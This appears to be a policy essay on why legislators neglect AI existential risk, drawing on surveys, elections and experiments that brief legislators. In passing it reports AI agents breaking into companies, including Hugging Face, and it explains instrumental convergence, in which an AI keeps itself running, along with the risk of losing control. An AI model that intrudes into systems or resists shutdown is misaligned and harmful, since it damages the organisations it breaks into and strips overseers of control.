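*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes policymakers as inclined to dismiss existential risk as "overblown and speculative". It cites no survey for this, so it isn't evidence of how many policymakers dismiss the risk, but it does offer a reason why one might.

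Serious critics have argued for some time that the danger is speculative. In December 2023 Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, submitted a statement to a Senate forum titled *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*. She objected to the phrase "God-like AI", popularised by the investor Ian Hogarth, arguing that such religious language conveys a story about reckless scientists but few facts. She also pointed out that people had feared the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Some physicists took the possibility seriously enough to write papers about it, but no such disaster has followed since the collider started up in 2008.

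The parallel is a fair reason not to trust a frightening story just because scientists tell it. But physicists had a good answer to the black hole worry, which was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years. Nobody has an equivalent observation for AI systems more capable than humans. Some of the people building advanced AI also warn that it might kill everyone, which the collider's builders did not do about their machine.

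A Brookings article made a more technical version of the argument that AI was not close to threatening anyone. Rapid growth can't continue forever in a finite world, and larger training runs seemed to be producing smaller gains. In a survey of 475 AI researchers by their professional association, 76% thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. According to the article, there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician.

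That last claim was soon out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had a system that could, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face. A politician who based her view of AI on that article in the summer of 2025 should probably reconsider.

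Some experts are still sceptical. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, still calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship, is artificial general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). They may both be right, but their claims are about which method will work and how soon. LeCun has proposed a different route to general intelligence, in which machines learn by interacting with the world. If it works, politicians will face the same danger somewhat later. An AI system also doesn't need general intelligence to break into a company.

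People can accept that the danger is real and still think present harms deserve the effort. Brookings takes roughly this position. It concedes that building general intelligence would be extremely risky before researchers learn to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, which it calls a major unsolved problem. But it welcomes policymakers' move away from existential risk for now, arguing that time and money are limited and other harms are more urgent.

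The usual reply is that a very large harm can deserve attention even when it is unlikely. Suppose a minister thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that AI kills everyone within 30 years. The UK has 69 million people, so that is 69,000 expected deaths, or 2,300 a year. About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads. By this measure, a risk she considers very unlikely is as serious as road accidents, which already have their own laws, budget and officials.

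But the calculation doesn't settle how she should spend her time. If a UK law could cut the risk by at most one part in a hundred, the expected benefit to the UK would be at most 23 lives a year, and a decent road safety scheme might save more. (Counting people in other countries or future generations would raise the figure enormously.) The one-in-a-thousand figure is also a guess, and a minister could reasonably distrust any policy whose value depends on it. So a politician can accept the argument about the size of the harm and still put AI low on her list because she doubts that she can reduce the risk. The choice is easier where one policy serves both purposes, as the Lords committee's safety tests might.

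Some parliamentarians have suggested to García Martínez that warnings about AI risk are a sales pitch, which she considers a fair concern. In reply, she points to Hinton and Bengio, and to some employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak publicly about the risks. That is strong evidence that those employees, at least, were sincere. Skeptics of AI risk can also be suspected of financial motives. Brookings discloses that Meta is an unrestricted donor, and says that donations don't influence its findings. In both cases, a possible financial motive is a good reason to check the argument, but it doesn't settle whether the argument is right.

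Finally, politicians can point out that the experts disagree. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Omaar thought policymakers couldn't tell which group was right, but still proposed an institute to agree on a definition of artificial general intelligence, develop tests for it, and plan what to do if someone builds it. She modeled it on the institute that searches for signs of extraterrestrial life. Her proposal seems like a sensible response to the disagreement, at least if the tests would give enough warning. If the engineers who inspected a bridge were evenly split on whether it would collapse, few ministers would keep it open without further checks.

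### Do experts who know more worry more?

If experts who aren't worried about AI haven't read the arguments for its danger, their disagreement gives politicians less reason to relax. To test whether unworried experts are less familiar with those arguments, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI, about two-thirds of them academics. He asked how familiar they were with four concepts from AI safety research and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

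Many respondents weren't familiar with the concepts. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as keeping itself running, because they help it achieve that goal. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests, or had only heard the name.

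Respondents who knew the concepts tended to be more concerned. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways for humans to supervise systems more capable than themselves) agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

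The relationship is weaker than his conclusion suggests. He writes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated is −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the differences in opinion. Knowing the concepts had almost no correlation (between −0.06 and 0.09) with agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a statement that 77% of respondents agreed with.

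Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The concepts also come from researchers who mostly think the danger is real, so the questionnaire partly measured how much time someone had spent around those researchers. Similarly, people who know a lot of astrological terms probably believe in astrology more than average, but this wouldn't mean that other people are sceptical because they haven't studied it.

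A small group of respondents could account for much of the result. About 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship that funded the study and included Field. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3 across the whole sample, those two gaps alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18 between familiarity and agreement, even if the two were unrelated within each group. The familiarity figures are assumptions, but not extreme ones.

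Self-selection, a common problem in surveys, may also have skewed the sample. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded, and he acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

To test cause and effect, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article on AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the argument, because each text took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people, around 22 per text, got past this stage. An hour's conversation with a politician might have a quite different effect.

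### What should happen when politicians get information?

The two explanations make different predictions about politicians who are currently unconcerned:

| | If they haven't heard the case | If they have heard it and doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| After a clear explanation of the danger | Many become concerned | Few change their minds |
| Who changes most | Those who knew least | Those whose particular doubt the explanation answers |
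| After an explanation that includes the best objections | Concern still rises | Concern stays about the same, or falls |
| After a serious incident or a jump in capabilities | Those with a good earlier briefing are mostly concerned already | Even those with a good earlier briefing become more concerned |
| What they ask about | How AI works | How anyone could know this |

The third row matters because most briefings come from one side. A politician might learn that Nobel laureates signed a warning about extinction, and then that 76% of researchers in one survey doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. Both facts are true and relevant. If her concern rises after the first and falls back after the second, she was more unsure which experts to believe than ignorant of the danger.

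The average effect of a briefing can't distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a briefing persuades 20% of unconcerned politicians. Perhaps only a quarter of them had never heard the case, and the briefing persuaded 80% of that quarter and nobody else. Or perhaps none of them had heard it, and the briefing persuaded 20% of the whole group. In the first case, the politicians who remain unconcerned have already heard the argument, so repeating the briefing would be mostly pointless. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would need to ask politicians beforehand what they know and doubt, and then compare them with similar politicians who received no briefing.

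Signatures are an even rougher guide. About a third of the parliamentarians in García Martínez's first account agreed to support ControlAI's campaign, far more than one would expect if nearly all had already considered and rejected the argument. It is harder to tell why the other two-thirds didn't sign.

Information may also change what politicians think about without making them more worried. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* describes this happening when researchers from the Oxford Martin School presented evidence on AI to parliamentarians. The same evidence led some to ask about national security and others about economic growth, skills or the UK's position in the world, depending on their interests and responsibilities. A member whose constituents need jobs can understand a briefing on advanced AI and still respond by asking about data centres.

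## How do elections and competing issues push AI risk down the agenda?

A politician who accepts that advanced AI is dangerous still has to win re-election. Prevention is awkward for her because its drawbacks, such as a higher tax or a complaint from a large local employer, come first and are easy to see. If the policy works, the disaster never happens, so she can't show voters what she prevented. Voters also judge her on a fixed date, which may come well before the disaster would have happened. Meanwhile, an opponent can promise to spend the same money on a hospital.

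All of this is plausible, but it depends on how voters actually treat politicians who spend money on prevention.

### Do voters reward prevention?

The best-known evidence is about natural disasters in the United States. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage. They separated relief, such as compensating farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning, and estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending in the three years before an election. They compared each county with itself at other elections, after removing the national swing, so that a county that always votes Republican or always floods wouldn't distort the result.

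Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of about $27,000 per additional vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and this isn't just because the estimate was noisy. Using the 95% ranges implied by the published standard errors, the highest estimate for preparedness is only about a third of the lowest estimate for relief.

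Yet disaster preparedness was very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Given the standard error, the first figure could be as low as about $1.60 or as high as $13, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. It is also an average, so the next project funded might prevent less damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about 16 times as much on disaster relief as on preparedness.

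Voters' failure to reward such a good investment had more to do with who received the money than with confusion over which president deserved the credit. If confusion were the reason, they should at least have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term, but they didn't. They rewarded payments that went directly to individuals, but not relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris. The usual summary, that voters prefer cures to prevention, is therefore slightly wrong. Preparedness rarely involves direct payments to individuals, and neither does a law that requires companies to test AI systems before release.

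Preparedness spending was also too small for many people to have noticed. It never exceeded $1.59 per person over three years, excluding a firefighting programme that grew after the September 11 attacks.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters want prevention and would reward it if they knew about it. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors, some of whom had raised disaster spending through higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, while others had declined to. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief.

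People can easily praise a hypothetical governor because they will never pay that governor's taxes, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found that voters had approved 9 of the 11 disaster prevention measures that state legislatures put to them in general elections since 1990. That is 82%, compared with 75% for all such referendums, a difference of less than one measure. This suggests that voters don't single out prevention for rejection, but not that they especially favor it.

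The two studies can be reconciled because everyone in the survey learned what the governor had spent and on what, while hardly anyone learns this in a real election. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. Politicians may therefore neglect prevention partly because they misjudge voters, and those who want credit for prevention have to spend time and money telling voters about it.

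### Does the calendar explain inaction?

If a disaster has a 5% chance of happening in any given year, the chance that it doesn't happen in the two years before an election is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Voters will therefore usually have no disaster to blame on a politician who ignored the risk.

Now suppose she could pass a law that halves the yearly chance to 2.5%. The law would annoy enough people to cost her 1 percentage point of the vote, while a disaster on her watch would cost her 10. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on when voters judge her:

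| Time until the election | Chance of disaster without the law | Chance with the law | Expected loss of votes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (US House) | 9.8% | 4.9% | 0.5 points |
| 4 years (US president) | 18.5% | 9.6% | 0.9 points |
| 6 years (US Senate) | 26.5% | 14.1% | 1.2 points |
| 20 years | 64.2% | 39.7% | 2.4 points |

The law subtracts 1 point, so on balance it loses votes for a House member and, narrowly, for a president. It gains votes for a senator at the start of her term. The law is clearly worth having over 20 years, but no politician's next election is that far away.

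This argument is much weaker if the danger is close. Suppose an expert tells a newly elected US senator that humans could permanently lose control of AI within one to three years. That is well within her six-year term, and within the five-year maximum for a UK parliament. If she believes the warning, the date of her next election gives her no reason to wait. So if she does nothing, she must doubt the warning, doubt that she can help, or care more about something else.

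Many warnings about AI cover a period that extends well past the next election. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, that put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, which leaves about a 98% chance of surviving the two years between US House elections. More of the risk would probably fall near the end of the decade, when AI systems would be more capable. That makes the first two years look even safer to a politician, although prevention may have to start then.

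Voters can punish a government for a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, but no voters would be left to punish it for human extinction. A politician who cared only about votes would therefore give extinction no weight, even if it were imminent. But politicians also want to stay alive, and most have families, so one who really believed the warning would have a much stronger motive to act than re-election.

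Members of the House of Lords never face voters, so comparing them with MPs is a rough test of how much elections matter. If elections were the main obstacle, peers should be much more worried about AI than MPs are. Some peers have pressed hard for AI laws, but the Lords committee that studied AI in 2024 still thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated. Peers differ from MPs in many other ways, so this doesn't prove much, but it suggests that policymakers' disbelief would persist even without elections.

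### What competes with AI for attention?

Politicians who believe the warning still have to find time to act on it. A legislature has limited days for debate, and every bill needs people to draft it and a committee to examine it. The US House went into recess in September 2026 with AI bills still pending. A government with room for 20 bills a year will probably pass nothing on the issue it ranks 25th, even if most voters want a law.

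Polls on concern about AI can be misleading because people in many countries say they are worried when asked about it directly, but name other issues when asked what matters most.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of it. But the survey's respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Some of their other answers may reflect concern about AI, since a person who fears losing her job to a chatbot might choose unemployment.

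Public worry about AI was, if anything, more visible by 2026. In September, 64% of Americans in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing "too fast" (Associated Press, 2026). Two months later, most midterm voters expected AI to do more harm than good. Yet when the exit poll asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). Republican voters put immigration second. About nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor in their vote, and about as many said the same of government corruption. There was also a war with Iran, which most voters thought was a mistake.

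To see why this gap matters to a politician, suppose that in a district of 100,000 voters, 64% want stricter rules on AI and 36% don't, but only 2% of each side would change their vote over it. A candidate who backs stricter rules gains 1,280 votes and loses 720. Her net gain is 560 votes, just over half a percent of the district's voters, even though nearly two-thirds of them agree with her. If an industry group responds with advertisements that cost her 1,000 votes, she ends up with a net loss of 440. She may also have less time to spend on prices, where many more votes are at stake.

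Extinction may be a poor place for campaigners to start if they want voters to care more about AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The finding calls for some caution because the paper argues for campaigning on everyday harms, and the tests came before AI agents started breaking into companies in 2026.

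### The UK's missing AI bill

Labour won the UK general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, the UK still had no such law. The government had hinted at a bill for some time but had not published a consultation on one, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*. Andy Burnham had by then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and he had not moved a bill forward either.

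Elections don't explain this delay well. Labour had a large majority and up to five years before the next election, so this was the best time to pass a law that some people might dislike. The promise also matched public opinion.

Competing issues and indecision explain more. Parliament's main fight over AI in this period was about copyright, and it delayed a separate data bill as the two Houses sent that bill back and forth. Ministers, who were hearing frequently from AI companies, also couldn't settle what a law on advanced AI was for. They needed to know what the bill would do before they could ask for a place in the legislative programme. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

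The drawbacks of waiting became clearer that autumn. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models only if their developers agree. Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, which Mondaq describes as a first for a major model. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused". A Commons committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's safeguards and wanted a regulator with the power to pause risky training. A government spokesperson said only that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", as quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

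Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went much further in September with a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by making the authorities unable to do their jobs. Its second reading, the first proper debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. But it was a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government, and such bills rarely become law without the government's help.

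*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed adding a clause on AI to a bill on another subject, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Peers had already been trying to use the same bill. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, one wanted to give the AI Security Institute legal powers, and another proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience, an idea the government resisted.

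A clause in a bill already moving through Parliament doesn't need its own slot in the legislative timetable, and after the summer's cyberattacks, AI risk fitted a cybersecurity bill. The tactic is consistent with Kingdon's account of how issues reach the agenda. Its drawback is that a cybersecurity law may not cover dangers unrelated to hacking.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the US congressional elections of November 2026, and on both sides. They spent mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

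| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

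Anthropic had given half of the $80 million that Public First's fundraising arm had raised by one point in the campaign, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

Leading the Future had a much higher win rate, 85% against 59%, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its support. A super PAC that backed only certain winners would have a perfect record without affecting who sits in Congress, though the winners might be grateful for its help.

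Bores's race is more informative because both sides fought for it. He had written New York's AI safety law, and in June he lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. His supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, so his loss isn't good evidence that industry money beat him. But if the aim was to frighten other politicians, the campaign could work without having decided the race, because they could see that the author of an AI law had attracted an $8 million campaign against him and lost.

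The victory also hurt the winners' fundraising. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and in October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he wouldn't give again. By then both networks had mostly stopped spending on candidates in competitive races. According to an Intercept analysis summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. This was partly strategic. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future thought money was more effective in primaries at making candidates known and shaping their views on AI.

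Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, was a late exception. Committees close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her, and she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

The money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. The group can still get some of what it wants without many loyal members of Congress, because stopping a bill is much easier than passing one.

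These sums were also small compared with other spending in the election. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million and the crypto industry spent $166 million, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

### Can elections push AI up the agenda?

The midterms suggested that AI is not too obscure to matter in an election. Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, made it central to his campaign and won a House seat. Scott Wiener, who wrote AI legislation in California, also won a House seat. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that AI "risks human extinction".

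Most of the other candidates who ran against the AI industry campaigned against data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Among them, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their choice for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres.

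The backlash against data centres was mostly about their immediate effects rather than dangerous AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and that group includes people who dislike technology companies but have never thought about losing control of AI.

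It is also unclear how many votes the issue moved. The researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after accounting for party and ideology. But voters who had already settled on a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres, which would produce the same pattern. Most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area and voted Republican anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Democrats also benefited from Trump's 38% approval rating, high prices, and the tendency of the president's party to lose seats in midterms.

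Politicians can change their behaviour without a clean estimate of the effect, though. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, predicted that members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's money. Some had changed course before the election. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had promoted the state as the "epicenter of AI development" but then announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He still lost to Hinojosa. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that after the results, Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to "plant new forests".

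Elections can push AI up the agenda when voters can see a harm and know whom to blame for it. Data centres meet both conditions, and voters can watch a politician block one. Loss of control over AI meets neither until something goes badly wrong. Public anger about data centres may still help, because a committee chair who wins votes by investigating AI companies can ask about safety tests as well as electricity bills. But a politician could block every data centre in her district, take the credit, and leave the companies free to train the same models elsewhere.

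## Do expert information and stories move legislators? What experiments show

Campaigners can give politicians information, even though they can't move an election date or lower food prices. It is hard to tell from observation alone whether the information has any effect, because politicians choose whom they listen to and the people who brief them choose whom to brief.

### Why random assignment matters

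Suppose a parliament invites 200 members to a talk on AI risk and 40 attend. Thirty of the attendees were already worried about AI, as were 40 of the 160 members who stayed away. Even if the talk changed nobody's mind, a survey the following week would find that 75% of attendees are worried, compared with 25% of the rest.

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) reports that in the lower house of a US state legislature, members who had served in the military cosponsored, or publicly signed on to, 10.4% of the bills on veterans' affairs, compared with 5.4% for other members. Those who had served may have known more about the bills or just cared more about veterans, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle which explanation is right.

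If a coin toss decides which members are invited to a briefing, those who were already worried will be split roughly equally between the two groups. A later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must then come from the briefing. Researchers also have to keep invited members who don't attend in the invited group. If they compare only those who attend with everyone else, the attendees may include a larger share of members who were already worried.

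### Six emails about AI

The most direct experiment on legislators and AI took place in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions, assigned at random, of an invitation to a webinar that December.

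Some offices received an email with a story, either about growing competition between the United States and China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Other offices received more neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type of email came in two versions, one emphasising technological competition and the other ethics.

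Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether each office clicked through to further material, and whether anyone registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. Emails with an ethical framing drew as much engagement as those with a competitive framing, regardless of the legislator's party.

The percentages are relative to the control group's rate of engagement, which appears in neither the study's abstract nor the researchers' own summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Without that rate, we can't say how many more offices engaged. If 5% of the control group engaged, a 34% increase raises the rate to 6.7%, or 17 more offices for every thousand emails. If 20% engaged, the increase is 68 offices per thousand. The control group's rate is unlikely to be much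 below 5%, because with three groups of about 2,400 offices each, a 28% increase on a smaller base would be hard to distinguish from chance. It may not be very high either, since only 1.8% of state legislators answered the survey that Jacobson and the same two researchers emailed that winter, though clicking a link is much less work than filling in a questionnaire.

At a base rate of 5%, the gap between stories and expert information would be about seven offices out of 2,400. That is too small to show that either works better, but the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of a full percentage point.

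The 2024 summary describes the stories as "at least as persuasive as expert information", which goes beyond what the experiment measured. A click shows that someone in the office, possibly an intern, was curious enough to look. A legislator who thinks worries about AI are silly might click, and one who is already convinced might not. The researchers did not ask legislators afterwards what they believed, or track votes or bills.

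Offices engaged much more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most but are harder to reach. The higher engagement in states without an AI law is more encouraging, since it suggests that legislators are more open to information when an issue is new to them.

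### Fifteen minutes with an intern

To test whether information changes what legislators do, Zelizer persuaded a southern state's veterans caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, to take him on as an unpaid intern. He describes the experiment in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), a Niskanen Center podcast episode. In early 2015 he met 76 legislators, about three-quarters of the lower house. The house had 16 veterans' bills before it, and for each legislator he picked four at random and explained them in a meeting of about 15 minutes. He also provided a one-page report on each bill, covering the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. He told legislators that the caucus hadn't endorsed any of the bills.

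Nobody refused a meeting, and all but two took place in person. This removes the usual worry that only interested politicians turn up.

Zelizer briefed each legislator on some bills and not others, so he could compare 304 legislator-bill pairs that had a briefing with 912 that did not. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had discussed with them and 8.1% of the others. The published version of the study, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), describes this as a 60% increase. In absolute terms it is about 5 percentage points, or one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill. The 95% range runs from about 1 point to nearly 10, so gaining one cosponsor could take anywhere from about 10 to 90 briefings.

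The sixteen bills included one with a serious drafting error, which Zelizer's briefings pointed out. It was also by far the most popular bill, and accounted for almost half of all the cosponsorships in the study. One can work out from the published figures what happened with and without it:

| | Cosponsored without a briefing | Cosponsored after a briefing |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 bills | 74 of 912 (8.1%) | 41 of 304 (13.5%) |
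| The flawed bill | 43 of 55 (78%) | 13 of 21 (62%) |
| The other 15 bills | 31 of 857 (3.6%) | 28 of 283 (9.9%) |

On the other 15 bills, a briefing nearly tripled the rate of cosponsorship, but the absolute gain was still only about 6 points. Excluding a single bill raises the relative increase from 60% to more than 170% but barely changes the absolute effect, which is why the missing base rate in the AI study matters so much.

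The flawed bill is also the best evidence that legislators took in what Zelizer told them. Support for this bill fell, when it should have risen if the meetings had worked by reminding legislators that a bill existed or by making them feel friendly towards the caucus. Of the 21 legislators who had heard about the error, 16 voted for the bill, compared with 51 of the other 55. The 21 seem to have hesitated even though the sponsor had fixed the error before the vote. But the numbers are small, and if three more of the 21 had voted yes, the gap in the vote would have almost disappeared. Zelizer also warns that he singled out this bill only after seeing what happened to it.

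### Who changed their position?

The briefings mostly moved legislators who were already inclined to support the bill. Zelizer scored this inclination by how many of the sponsor's other bills a legislator had cosponsored. Among legislators with an average score, a briefing raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%. Among those with low scores, it made little difference. When he uses only scores from before the experiment, the pattern is weaker and could be due to chance, so it is less certain than the main result.

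A simple model explains why this might happen. Suppose a legislator cosponsors a bill only when her support for it reaches 8 out of 10, and a briefing raises everyone's support by one point. The legislators who started between 7 and 8 become cosponsors. Everyone else's support rises by the same amount, but nobody can see this from the list of cosponsors, because those legislators are still below 8 or were already above it.

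Zelizer concludes that information can increase polarisation, because legislators who were already sympathetic became supporters while the others did not change their positions. But discussion reduced partisan division in another of his experiments, in which a bipartisan caucus of first-term members chose bills at random to discuss at its meetings. Discussing a bill increased support for it, and cosponsorship rose most among members outside the sponsor's party. Without a discussion, legislators were less willing to support a bill from the other party than one from their own, even when the two sponsors were equally close to them ideologically. Discussion nearly eliminated this difference. The result is encouraging for anyone seeking support from both parties, but the participants were new legislators who had chosen to join a bipartisan group.

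### Do legislators pass it on?

Members of this legislature shared offices in pairs, and their assistants sat together in an outer room. Zelizer, who had a desk there, noticed that the assistants talked all day and suspected that what he told one legislator would reach the other. He ran the experiment again in 2016 to test this.

When he briefed one legislator, the officemate also seemed to become more likely to cosponsor the bill. In his dissertation, he estimated this effect at nearly 80% of the effect of a direct briefing. After publishing a later version, he put it at about 60% in the Niskanen Center interview. The effect on officemates appeared only for bills that reached the floor, so legislators may look to a colleague mainly when they have to vote.

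Something similar seems to happen in the US Congress, although the evidence there isn't randomised. In the same episode, the political scientist Christian Fong describes studying what happened when a member joined a committee mid-term, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who often cosponsored that member's bills then voted with the member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. They already voted together 73% of the time, so there was little disagreement left to remove.

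A campaign that convinces one respected member of AI risk may therefore win over others without further effort. But cues can also spread doubt, for example if the colleague whom everyone trusts on technology thinks that extinction is science fiction. Zelizer cautions against applying his figures to contested or prominent issues, where he expects much less to spread because legislators already know more.

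### Does it matter who the expert works for?

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four more experiments, this time with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), they report no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions on either of two public measures.

This is the most important result to set against Zelizer's earlier one, and he worked on both. The obvious explanation for the difference is that a caucus intern who says he has no position on a bill is easier to believe than someone whose job is to get it passed. The bills and legislatures may also have differed in other ways, and the experiments could have missed a small effect, such as an extra 1 percentage point of support. Even that might be worth having, since a conversation with a legislator takes few resources. But four experiments found no detectable effect, which is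 a good reason not to assume that the 2015 result would hold for anyone who brings a fact sheet to a meeting with a legislator.

Groups that warn about AI risk want particular laws, as lobbyists do, but many have no product to sell. Whether a legislator treats them as experts or as lobbyists probably depends on how they introduce themselves and who vouches for them.

### Mayors, taxes and research in Congress

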